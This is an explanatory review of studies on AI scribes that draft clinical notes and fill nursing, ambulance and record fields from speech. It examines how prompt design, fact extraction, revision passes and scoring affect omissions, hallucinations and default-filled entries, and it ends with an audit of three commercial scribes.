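Even with 25 randomly chosen consultations, a true rate of 11% affected notes would be hard to rule out, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of finding none.

In practice the uncertainty is larger, because TORTUS compared successive prompts on the same consultations. Each revision could correct the mistakes reviewers had just found in those transcripts, so the improvement may not carry over to new consultations. A fair estimate would need consultations that nobody had used while writing the prompt. On its website, the company nevertheless presents the fall from 61 major omissions to none as one of its "breakthrough improvements".

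The labels warrant caution because Tortus has an interest in the outcome, its senior clinicians settled the final labels, and the paper does not report how often the two outside doctors agreed. However, Asgari and colleagues published nearly all of their prompts word for word, along with two designs that made the notes worse. Outsiders can therefore check what the company changed between experiments, which is rarely possible with commercial scribes.

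### Four instructions for an empty heading

The published prompts give several conflicting instructions about what to do when the transcript has no information. Allergies are a good example because the prompts mention them explicitly.

| Instruction | Experiments | What the note contains if nobody mentions allergies |
|---|---|---|
| Write "[NOT MENTIONED]" | 1–11 and 13–16 | A missing-value marker |
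| Leave out any section without information | 1, 4, 7, 8, 13 and 14 | Nothing |
| Always record whether drug allergies are present | 8–11, 13, 14 and 16 | No accurate entry is possible |
| If no allergies are mentioned, write "No known allergies" | 16 | A false statement |

The prompt for Experiment 8, one of the company's two best, contains the first three. A model can follow both of the first two by using the marker for a single missing item and dropping a heading only when its whole section is empty, but the prompt doesn't explain this. "[NOT MENTIONED]" reminds the clinician who signs the note to ask about allergies or to add an answer that the microphone missed. If the heading is absent, the clinician has to notice the gap.

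The doctors' labels can't show which instruction works best, because neither a missing heading nor a marker is an error under the study's definitions if nobody discussed the topic. The researchers also don't report how often the model omitted a heading or used a marker.

In experiment 16, Tortus put the SOAP note through a method it had developed to let users customise a template. The new prompt instructs the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" under any heading without information. But for allergies, the instruction is "if none are mentioned just say 'No known allergies'". This makes the model fill in a default, which HL7's definition of "nil known" forbids.

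Whoever wrote the line may have meant it for visits in which the doctor asked about allergies and the patient named none, but it applies equally to visits in which allergies never came up. A clearer instruction would specify a different entry for each case.

Compared with Experiment 8, the new method produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions. The allergy line may have contributed, but its effect can't be isolated because the new prompt also merged several headings, dropped the "unknown" status and asked for full sentences and a comprehensive note. Asgari and colleagues do not report how many of the extra hallucinations concerned allergies. Running the same prompt with only that line changed would test its effect, ideally on consultations in which nobody mentions allergies.

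### Extracting facts before drafting

In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first had to break the transcript down into "atomic facts", statements too small to divide further, such as "the patient is male" and "the patient sometimes has trouble sleeping". It then wrote the note from that list.

The results were much worse than those of Experiment 3, which used a similar template. Hallucinations rose from 9 to 54, or from about one for every three notes to about two per note, and omissions from 138 to 235. Tortus considered the errors too numerous for a safety assessment to be worthwhile.

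The workflow explains part of this. In the second step, the model received the list of facts but not the transcript, so it couldn't recover facts that the first step had missed or correct those that were wrong. Splitting a conversation into separate statements can also lose the order of events and the connection between a question and its answer. When the model then joins the statements into a history, it may connect them in ways that the conversation doesn't support. Asgari and colleagues don't say how many errors arose at each step. The first prompt also looks like a leftover from another task, because it calls the model a "medical coding assistant" and warns it about its "code decisions".

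A later version of the idea worked better. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write SOAP notes from Thai outpatient visits. Their prompt tells the model to list the facts, attach a short supporting passage from the transcript to each, and rate each fact's importance on a six-level scale, from facts that affect the diagnosis down to irrelevant ones. The third level is for facts that a record must contain whatever the complaint, such as drug allergies. The model then writes the note in the same response, with the transcript still available.

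The researchers compared this with an ordinary prompt on 44 real visits to a Thai clinic. LLM judges scored the notes.

| Model and prompt | Note statements supported by the transcript | Reference facts included | Important facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 92.5% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4, facts first | 98.3% | 62.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | 86.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
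| Gemini 3.1 Pro, facts first | 89.2% | 58.4% | 67.9% |

Both models improved on every measure, and the results on another 50 visits were similar. Giving the model the transcript while it writes the note is a plausible reason for the improvement, but ASCRIBE also differs from Experiment 5 in its models, language, supporting passages and ranking of facts. Removing the transcript before the model writes the note, and changing nothing else, would show how much the transcript matters.

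The scoring may also favour the new method, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew up the reference facts using the same definition of a fact and the same six levels. A prompt with instructions to look for exactly such facts has an advantage when the judge counts them. This matters less for the first column, which measures support in the transcript. Kalavantavanich and colleagues checked their judges against only one physician. Even the best result leaves out a quarter of the important facts.

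Letting a model reason before it writes does not always improve the note. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, switched on the built-in reasoning modes of three models. GPT-5.4's notes became less similar to the reference notes on all three datasets, with the largest fall on PriMock57. Two LLM judges also scored its notes lower, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The other two models' similarity scores changed little.

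Faisal used only ten consultations from PriMock57, and similarity to a reference note is a poor measure of clinical errors because an accurate note can use different words. The judges also saw the reference note. Still, the drop for GPT-5.4 shows that developers can't assume a reasoning mode will help. ASCRIBE gives the model the specific task of finding facts and the passages that support them, whereas a general reasoning mode leaves room for speculation about diagnoses that nobody discussed. Faisal did not examine whether such speculation caused the drop.

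### A second call to revise the draft

A model can also use more computation by checking the note after writing it. In Experiments 14 and 15, Tortus sent the draft and the transcript back to GPT-4 with a long revision prompt. The prompt defined hallucination and omission rates, listed common mistakes, such as adding a diagnosis or missing a patient's "no", and set a goal of no hallucinations and as few omissions as possible. GPT-4 returned only the corrected note.

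Experiment 14 started from the Experiment 8 prompt, which already produced few major errors. The revised notes had slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations. Experiment 15 started from a prompt like that of Experiment 3, which the researchers called the "Bad SOAP" note, and revision reduced both major hallucinations and major omissions. A second call seems most useful when the first draft is poor, and improving the first prompt may cost less than adding a second call. These comparisons used 25 notes each, so small differences could be due to chance.

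Unlike the drafting step in Experiment 5, the revision step had access to the transcript, so it could restore a lost fact, but only if the model noticed that the fact was missing. Finding such gaps is hard for language models, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a way to make the task more specific. The system first builds a knowledge graph, a network of the medical concepts in the consultation, each linked to the places where someone mentions it. It then works through three steps:

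1. The model lists the concepts that already appear in the draft.
2. The system compares that list with the graph and picks out every concept that the draft lacks, whether in the same words or in similar ones.
3. The model receives those missing concepts, each with up to two quoted passages from the transcript, and must deal with every one.

If nothing is missing, the draft stays as it is. The paper reports that a softer instruction tends to produce a note almost identical to the draft. The Tortus prompt was closer to a softer instruction, since it gave the model the goal and left it to find the gaps. The graph method's weak point is that a fact missing from the graph will not appear on the list of missing concepts.

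*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a scribe for remote consultations. GPT-4o drafts three subsections of the note separately, and a second call verifies each one. The developers chose not to generate the Objective section because it depends mainly on what the clinician sees and examines. This removes a common place for invented findings, but the clinician has to write the section.

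### Are the notes better than a doctor's?

Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as "sub-human clinical error rates". They base this on a comparison with *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), which studied notes from all 57 PriMock consultations.

In that earlier study, five general practitioners listened to each consultation and corrected five notes on it. The doctor who conducted the consultation wrote one, and older language models wrote the other four. The reviewers did not know that a person had written one of the notes. On average, they found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in a doctor's note, compared with 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in a model's.

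The comparison is uneven because Asgari and colleagues set their counts of major errors in the whole note beside Moramarco and colleagues' counts of all errors in the Subjective part alone. Adding the minor errors to Asgari and colleagues' counts brings the omission figures much closer together.

| Notes | Errors counted | Incorrect or unsupported statements per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|---|
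| Doctors, in Moramarco and colleagues | All, Subjective part only | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, Experiment 8 | Major only, whole note | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4, Experiment 8 | All, whole note | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, Experiment 11 | All, whole note | 0.12 | 2.2 |

GPT-4 still does well in this table, particularly on unsupported statements, but the two groups of reviewers counted omissions differently. The general practitioners worked from the audio and listed missing facts. The doctors in the Tortus study marked missing sentences in a transcript, so one fact spread over several short sentences could count more than once.

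The general practitioners also disagreed widely with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. The usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Some reviewers wanted a thorough note, while others wanted only the most important facts, so the figure of 3.9 omissions partly reflects these different preferences.

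A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes in which reviewers had reported errors. One note did contain an error. It said that the patient's wife and children were ill with vomiting, but the patient had said that one child had vomited and the others were well. The other note listed conditions that the doctor had inferred from the conversation. The reviewers had counted these as errors, but the senior clinician found nothing wrong with the note.

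Experiment 17 offers a fairer comparison, because Tortus had clinicians write notes from the same transcripts and put them through the same review. The clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations than GPT-4's notes in Experiment 8 but fewer omissions, so GPT-4 did not do better than the clinicians overall. However, doctors do not normally write notes from a transcript of someone else's consultation.

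### Revised prompts for intensive-care rounds

The Tortus experiments used a model from 2023 and short conversations between two people. Verma, Bains and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in a harder setting, intensive care unit rounds, in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026). On these rounds, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff discuss each patient together, often with interruptions. The researchers used human-checked transcripts of simulated rounds, so the study tests note drafting and leaves out most speech-recognition errors.

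In the first phase, the researchers revised a prompt three times, using one case and several models. Two physicians listed the facts from the case that the progress note should contain. They classified each fact as correct, omitted or partly wrong, and added any invented facts to the list. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Prompt | Main change | Omitted | Partly wrong | Invented | Correct |
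|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Detailed intensive-care template | 31.6% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 57.3% |
| Version 2 | Assigned role, instructions to be complete | 28.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Version 3 | Required subsection for orders and medication | 16.9% | 9.3% | 0% | 73.8% |
| Version 4 | Wording adapted to Claude, orders split into new and discontinued | 18.0% | 11.6% | 1.2% | 69.2% |

A general instruction to be complete helped only a little. The largest improvement came with version 3, which added a subsection for orders and medication and asked for more detail in the plan. This supports the most credible lesson from the Tortus experiments, that a model omits less when the prompt specifies the kinds of facts to include. The new subsection suited these transcripts especially well because the teams ended their discussions by listing the day's orders.

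The researchers chose version 4 for the next phase, although it did slightly worse than version 3. With only one case, the difference may mean nothing. The revision from version 1 to version 2 had helped Claude a little, but it lowered another model's share of correct facts from 66% to 43%. Developers therefore need to retest the same prompt when they change models.

In the second phase, Verma and colleagues kept version 4 and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five cases. The newer model got 80% of the facts right, against 69% for the older one, and cut omissions from 21.6% to 9.3%. Invented facts rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, although with five cases this increase was not statistically significant. The newer model's notes averaged 1,094 words, against 535. The study doesn't show whether it selected facts better or just wrote more, and longer notes take clinicians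 longer to check.

The invented facts often appeared under template headings for topics the team had not discussed. To avoid omissions, the researchers had divided the plan into subsections for most organ systems, and the models sometimes wrote plans for hormonal or blood disorders that nobody had mentioned. In one note, the model wrote that the patient did not need a transfusion, and in another it gave a cause for the patient's anemia. Another note included a plan to clarify the patient's code status (whether to attempt resuscitation), though nobody discussed it in the transcript. A colleague reading the note later could mistake such entries for the team's clinical decisions.

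The reviewers judged that most errors had little or no potential for harm. But they knew which model had written each note, and two of the three had helped develop the prompt. Their initial agreement was moderate (kappa 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of the five cases had also been used to write the prompt, which probably made the results look a little better than they would on new cases.

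In both studies, detailed instructions reduced omissions, with some sign that hallucinations increased. Verma and colleagues leave finding a prompt that avoids this trade-off to future work. One useful test would be to give the same model the same detailed template with and without a missing-value marker under each organ system, and count the invented plans.

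## Spoken nursing and ambulance reports turned into record fields

Hospital nurses enter most of their observations in a flowsheet, a table in the electronic record with a row for each thing they might measure or notice, such as pulse, pain or urine colour. Software that fills in a flowsheet from speech has to pick the right rows, enter a permitted value in each and leave the rest empty. A dictation typically covers about a dozen of the hundreds of rows.

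### From a dictation to rows in a table

*Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that turns spoken nursing reports into record fields in three steps. A nurse might say, "Her temp's thirty-eight two, sats are ninety-four, she's a bit queasy, and she walked to the bathroom with one of us helping."

1. **Segmentation.** A language model cuts the transcript into consecutive pieces, each covering one clinical topic. "She's a bit queasy" becomes one piece.
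2. **Retrieval.** The system compares each piece with the rows of the hospital's schema and keeps the rows closest in meaning. For this piece, the shortlist should include "Nausea".
3. **Extraction.** A language model receives the piece and the shortlist, finds the relevant words and converts them to a value that the row permits, here "yes".

The retrieval step shortlists rows because a hospital's schema can have thousands of them, more than most models can process at once. The extraction step can't fill in a row that is missing from the shortlist, which can cause omissions but also prevents it from inventing a value for that row.

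The model returns only the rows it fills in, so it doesn't need the "not filled" symbol used for required fields. However, a blank row could mean that the nurse didn't mention the topic or that the software missed it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score these systems against a reference, the set of entries that human annotators consider correct. A true positive (TP) is an entry that matches the reference. A false positive (FP) is an entry that the reference doesn't contain, and a false negative (FN) is a reference entry that the system failed to produce. Three scores follow from these counts:

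precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference entries that it found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

The nurse's dictation above has four reference entries: temperature 38.2, oxygen saturation 94, nausea "yes" and mobility "assistance of one". She didn't mention pain.

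| System's output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four entries correct | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mobility dropped | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All four correct, plus an invented "Pain: 0" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Temperature entered as 32.8 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

A wrong value lowers both scores because it adds an incorrect entry and leaves the correct one missing. Rows that are correctly blank don't count towards any score.

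The invented "Pain: 0" is an example of default-filling. It lowers precision only if the researchers check every row the system filled in. If they check only the four rows in the reference, the same output gets a perfect score, so a benchmark scored this way can't detect default-filling.

### The SYNUR dictations

Corbeil and colleagues tested their system on 149 nurse dictations from three hospitals. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 0.885 with only the instructions and the schema rows. Adding similar dictations with their correct entries raised this to 0.924. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved more, from 0.815 to 0.891.

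The hospital data are private, so the researchers also built a public dataset called SYNUR. They started with 80 fabricated dictations that nurses had checked for realism. GPT-4o listed the clinical concepts in these and expanded the list to 193, and an experienced nurse corrected it. GPT-4o then invented patient cases and wrote dictations for them, with hesitations and self-corrections. Expert nurses checked the dictations and marked the correct entries. The final dataset has 223 dictations with 3,000 observations.

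On SYNUR, GPT-4o scored 0.883 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.867, although GPT-4.1 did better at all three hospitals. Corbeil and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the dictations. The reference labels are also imperfect. Two annotators who labelled the same tenth of the dataset agreed 86.8% of the time (kappa 0.63), so a difference of a point or two between good systems means little.

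In a harder task from the same paper, models had to list the doctor's orders (medicines, laboratory tests, scans and follow-up visits) from simulated consultations. GPT-4o's F1 for finding the orders was only 0.68, without checking whether the details of each order were right. The gap between the two tasks fits the idea that dictation is easier to process than conversation, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

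### A shared task with 193 possible rows

*Overview of the MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026 Shared Task* (Michalopoulos, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on SYNUR. The thirteen teams could use the original 223 dictations to develop their systems, which the organisers then tested on 199 new ones. According to the MEDIQA-SYNUR task page, the new dictations also came from a simulation, and expert nurses again supplied the reference.

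On average, a dictation in the development data has about 13 reference entries, so around 180 of the 193 rows should stay blank. An entry counts as correct only if both the row and the value match the reference. Anything a system enters in a row that the nurses left blank is a false positive, so the benchmark penalises filling blank rows with default values.

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.804 with GPT-5.2. *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Hwang and Kwak, 2026) reports 0.796 with GPT-5.1 and a design close to the original three steps.

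Karim and Uzuner also ran an ablation, switching parts of their system on and off to see what each contributed. The first part supplied up to 30 similar dictations from the training data as examples, along with their correct entries. The second, schema pruning, replaced the full list of 193 rows with a shortlist for each dictation. The shortlist contained rows whose names resembled the dictation, rows filled in for the retrieved examples, and some common rows such as vital signs.

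| Model | Rows in the prompt | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | All 193 | No | 0.729 | 0.528 | 0.613 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shortlist | No | 0.746 | 0.640 | 0.689 |
| Llama 4 Scout | All 193 | Yes | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shortlist | Yes | 0.786 | 0.685 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | All 193 | No | 0.820 | 0.732 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.2 | Shortlist | No | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.761 |
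| GPT-5.2 | All 193 | Yes | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.2 | Shortlist | Yes | 0.817 | 0.735 | 0.774 |

Examples helped both models, mainly by reducing omissions. With the full schema, the examples raised GPT-5.2's recall by almost nine points but lowered its precision by more than three. Detailed prompts for consultation notes showed signs of the same trade-off.

Pruning helped Llama, especially without examples. For GPT-5.2 without examples, it raised recall by ten points and lowered precision by twelve. Karim and Uzuner attribute this to a "checklist-like bias", in which a short list of likely rows encourages the model to fill them in on weak evidence. This is a plausible account of default-filling, and it would matter to anyone designing a short template. But when GPT-5.2 had examples, pruning lowered recall by more than eight points, which the checklist bias doesn't explain. The shortlist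 may have left out needed rows, though Karim and Uzuner don't report how often this happened.

Hwang and Kwak's results show how much the schema matters. With examples but no schema rows, their system had a recall of 0.694 on the development data. Adding the ten most relevant rows for each segment raised recall to 0.847 and precision from 0.789 to 0.812. They didn't compare these ten rows with the full schema, so their result supports giving the model the relevant rows but provides little evidence on whether to leave out the others.

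Finally, Karim and Uzuner added a second pass to their best version. They gave GPT-5.2 the dictation, the schema and its own first answer, and told it to remove unsupported entries, correct format errors and add clearly supported observations that were missing. F1 rose from 0.803 to 0.804. The published percentages imply that the second pass produced four more correct entries out of about 2,700 and left the number of false positives at 608. Karim and Uzuner call the gain modest, but it is too small to justify a second call to the model.

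### What the false positives were

Of the 608 false positives in Karim and Uzuner's best version, 110 were wrong values in a correct row, and 498 were in rows that the reference left blank. Those 498 average two and a half per dictation, but an entry that isn't in the reference isn't necessarily invented.

Many of these errors came from how row numbers were formatted. Some row numbers in the reference had a leading zero, such as "03", while the system wrote "3", and the scoring program treated these as different rows. This accounted for 159 false positives and 147 false negatives. If all the entries behind those false negatives were otherwise correct, fixing the numbers would raise F1 from 0.804 to about 0.86, a bigger gain than the second pass achieved.

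That leaves roughly 340 extra entries, or 1.7 per dictation. Some were probably facts that the nurses had chosen not to record in the row the system used. The system filled in "Secondary diagnosis" 61 times, while the reference used it three times. Karim and Uzuner think the model often found real clinical information and put it in a row that the annotators seldom used. They don't report how many extra entries had no support in the dictation, which is the number needed to measure how often the model filled in default values.

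Another entry in the competition also over-filled records. George Washington University's *Route, Extract, and Verify*, a talk on that entry, identifies selecting too many concepts as the main source of error. The system narrows the list of rows, sends the dictation to models that specialise in different parts of the schema, and checks further when their outputs differ.

Omissions were nearly as common as extra entries. The best version missed 382 reference entries completely, although some of these were also numbering mismatches. Karim and Uzuner found that errors rose more with the number of facts in a dictation than with its length. Rows that summarise several remarks, such as "Mobility", were hard to fill in correctly. Free text was hard to match because the scoring required the exact wording. The reference described a patient's pain in words 12 times, and the system never matched it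 exactly, although some of its answers differed only slightly in phrasing.

Given these false positives, a better way to score blank rows would be to have annotators check whether the dictation supports each extra entry. Supported entries would count as disagreements about which row to use, and only unsupported entries would count as inventions.

### Four fields for Taiwanese nursing notes

A form with fewer fields makes it easier to choose the right field but leaves more room for error within each one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a system for a hospital in Taiwan, described in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*. Nurses dictate on a mobile device, mixing Mandarin with English medical terms. GPT-4o sorts the transcript into four free-text fields: Data (what the nurse observed), Action (what the nurse did),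 Response (how the patient responded) and Teaching (what the nurse explained to the patient). The nurse reviews the draft before uploading it to the record.

The researchers evaluated the system on 327 dictations from routine care. They used three transcripts of each, one typed by a person and two from versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The standard version had an error rate of 44.8%, measured per character for Chinese and per word for English. The version trained on nurses' speech had a rate of 6.7%.

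| Field | Notes with an entry in the reference | F1, human transcript | F1, adapted Whisper | F1, standard Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 257 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Action | 123 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Response | 123 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Teaching | 37 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Average of the four | | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Speech recognition errors lowered F1 most in the Action field, from 0.83 with human transcripts to 0.59 with standard Whisper. Even with perfect transcripts, GPT-4o made a fair number of errors in every field.

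Of the test's 1,308 fields (four in each note), 768 have no entry in the reference and should stay empty. But Su and colleagues scored each field only as present or absent, so the Action field would count as correct even if the draft named a different drug from the one the nurse gave. Any text counts as present, so "not mentioned" in a field that should be empty would count as an error unless someone removed it first.

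The high score for Data is less impressive than it looks. Because 257 of the 327 notes have an entry there, a program that always wrote something in the field would get an F1 of 0.88. GPT-4o seems to have come close to doing that. Su and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, but they do report how consistently GPT-4o filled in the field when it worked from the adapted Whisper transcript and from the human one. Agreement was 95.4% and kappa was 0.66. Kappa corrects for chance, and these two figures imply a chance agreement of

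(0.954 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.865

If GPT-4o fills in the Data field in a share p of the notes, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which gives a p of about 0.93. GPT-4o would then have filled in the field in about 303 of the 327 notes, about 46 more than in the nurses' reference, so it must have put text in most of the 70 fields that the reference left empty.

Some of the 46 or so extra Data entries were probably true statements in the wrong field, since a separate check found unsupported statements in fewer notes than that. An LLM judge looked for statements that the human transcript didn't support and found at least one in 26 notes (8%) when GPT-4o worked from the adapted Whisper transcript, and in 65 notes (20%) when it worked from the standard Whisper transcript.

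The judge was GPT-4o, which had also written the notes. It checked only whether the statements had support, so it couldn't detect facts the notes had left out. Su and colleagues acknowledge that nurses did not formally check the content, and they call for such a check to cover details such as drug doses and device settings.

The researchers compared a minimal prompt with one that specified the schema in detail. They chose the detailed prompt because it gave more complete notes and a higher F1 in preliminary tests, but they give no figures for the difference. Readers therefore can't tell whether the detailed prompt reduced omissions but also filled in more fields that should have stayed empty.

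### Ambulance crews and a temperature in two units

Ambulance crews have less time to dictate, so software would have to fill in their records from what they say to each other while they work. In 2025, researchers tested this on 40 training simulations of emergencies in young children, including seizures, low blood sugar and an overdose of clonidine (a drug that lowers blood pressure). Each simulation involved four to six ambulance clinicians and lasted about 9 to 14 minutes. The models worked from transcripts that medical experts had corrected, which removed most of the difficulty caused by noise and overlapping speech.

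One exchange shows why a field needs a clear definition. A crew member gives a child's temperature as 39.1 and adds that this is 102.4 Fahrenheit. The study's correct entry is "102.4 Fahrenheit". A model that returned "39.1 °C" would have the right temperature but could lose credit, while "39.1 Fahrenheit" would be a dangerous error even though every word of it came from the transcript. SYNUR avoids some of this ambiguity by putting the number and its unit in separate rows, but Hwang and Kwak found that its data sometimes give a temperature of 37.5 °C as "375". A simple program could catch such errors by checking that the value is possible for a living patient and that the Celsius and Fahrenheit readings agree.

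The researchers gave four models 23 fields to fill in. They also combined the models by choosing, for each field, the answer most similar to the other models' answers. The table shows F1 scores for some of the fields when the prompt included two examples per field.

| Field | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama 3 | Claude 3.5 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Temperature | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
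| Blood pressure | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Allergies | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Treatments | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Medication | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Past medical history | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Median of all 23 fields | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Simple facts such as age were easy to extract, while medication and medical history were hard for every model. These models are now old, so the differences between fields are more informative than the ranking of the models. Medication was hard partly because a crew may discuss several doses before giving one. The record should contain only the final decision, but the system had no step for merging earlier mentions with later ones.

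Combining the models gave the best overall result, though Gemini alone did better on allergies. Choosing the answer most like the others can also fill fields that should be blank. If three models enter "no known allergies" in such a field and the fourth leaves it empty, the method would favour the unsupported entry.

Ambulance experts then reviewed the combined system's entries for four of the recordings. They found 29 missing facts, including seven about medication and six about treatments. They also corrected 8 of the 26 medication entries. Half of those corrections were due to errors that remained in the transcripts, such as "V10W" for D10W, a sugar solution used to treat low blood sugar.

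The scoring counted spurious values as errors, so an invented entry could lower precision. But the researchers don't report how often the models filled in a field the crew never mentioned, and they discarded any information the models put under headings outside the 23 fields. In two of the three scenarios, the results have no score for the pupils field. The system may have correctly left it blank every time, or the scoring may have excluded the field and ignored anything the system entered there. A count of the simulations in which nobody mentioned the child's pupils, and of how often the system filled in the field in those simulations, would show which.

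## What three commercial AI scribes invented and left out

Most of the experiments so far tested models with prompts that the researchers had written or could read. A clinic usually buys a finished product and sees neither the prompt nor the model. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a count of errors in such products. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, identified only as A, B and C, and checked the 565 resulting notes.

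The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems. They tested no product of their own, so they lack the motive Tortus had to report low error rates. They have an interest in reporting high ones, because Composo benefits when scribes appear to need evaluation.

### From 13,678 candidate errors to 618 findings

None of the consultations involved a real patient. They came from four sources.

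| Source | Consultations | Notes | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriMock57 (British primary care) | 57 | 228 | 43.4% |
| ACI-BENCH (American clinic visits) | 45 | 180 | 28.3% |
| Composo's scenarios with planted traps | 30 | 120 | 18.3% |
| Composo's scenarios without planted traps | 10 | 37 | 13.5% |
| All | 142 | 565 | 31.3% |

The first set comes from *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), in which seven clinicians consulted 57 actors over telemedicine software. Each actor had a card describing a patient and an illness, and spoke on a mobile phone in an office with background noise. The second set comes from *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which adapted it from marketing demonstrations. Medical experts wrote some of the visits, and a doctor and a volunteer acted out the others. The traps in Composo's own scenarios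 are details that scribes tend to mishandle.

Each product received only the consultation, with no patient record, age or sex, and no visit date beyond what its own app supplied. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, each using a different template, so it produced half of all the notes.

Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes, it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact. In the twelfth, it looked for any other errors. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the researchers dropped the 7,780 that the model had rated unimportant.

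Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer, then reviewed the remaining 5,898 candidates. Both models were told to refute each candidate if refuting it was at all defensible. Both kept 423 candidates. They disagreed on another 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, for a total of 618 verified findings. Although Claude was reviewing its own proposals, it rejected more of them than GPT-5.5 did, 90.6% against 81.3%.

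The 618 findings include duplicates, because several passes could pick up the same mistake. The researchers had a model group findings that one correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes. The percentage of notes with a failure is a safer figure because double counting can't raise it.

### One note in three

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified failure. The worst note had 18 findings.

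Composo's own scenarios, which included planted traps, had a smaller share of faulty notes than the public sets, and leaving them out would raise this rate to 36.8%. Scribe A's double share of the notes also lowers the rate, which would be 34.7% if each product had equal weight. The rate depends far more on how strict the reviewers are. When the researchers re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under a lenient instruction, nearly every note had a failure.

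Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety. This is close to the usual definition of a major error, but the three-quarters share can't be generalized to all scribe errors because the importance filter and the hostile reviewers had already removed most of the minor ones.

The test itself may have caused some of the failures. A scribe connected to a clinic's record system would normally have the patient's name, sex and visit date, so it would be less likely to invent them. The researchers therefore recalculated the rate, first ignoring invented identities and then ignoring invented dates as well. They kept every note in the total and still counted a note as faulty if anything else was wrong with it.

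| Notes with at least one verified failure | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 21.3% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Without invented identities | 18.4% | 33.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% |
| Without invented identities or dates | 18.4% | 31.9% | 30.3% | 24.8% |

The two exclusions removed 137 findings but left only 37 more notes free of findings. The remaining 24.8% is a reliable estimate of the error rate in a clinic that connects the scribe to its patient records only if those records would prevent every invented identity and date but no other error. A medication list in the record might also stop a product from entering the wrong drug, and an out-of-date record could cause errors when the patient contradicts it.

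The table is also a poor guide to which product is best. Scribe C has the highest rate in the first row and Scribe B in the last, but neither difference is statistically meaningful. Scribe A looks better throughout, but it worked from a transcript, so it could not make speech recognition errors. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products.

### The main types of failure

The researchers used software to group findings with similar descriptions, which gave 17 types. The table shows seven of them, which account for 386 of the 618 findings. The last column was added for this report because the researchers' scheme has no separate class for default-filling.

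| Type of failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | Omission, default-filling and other hallucination |
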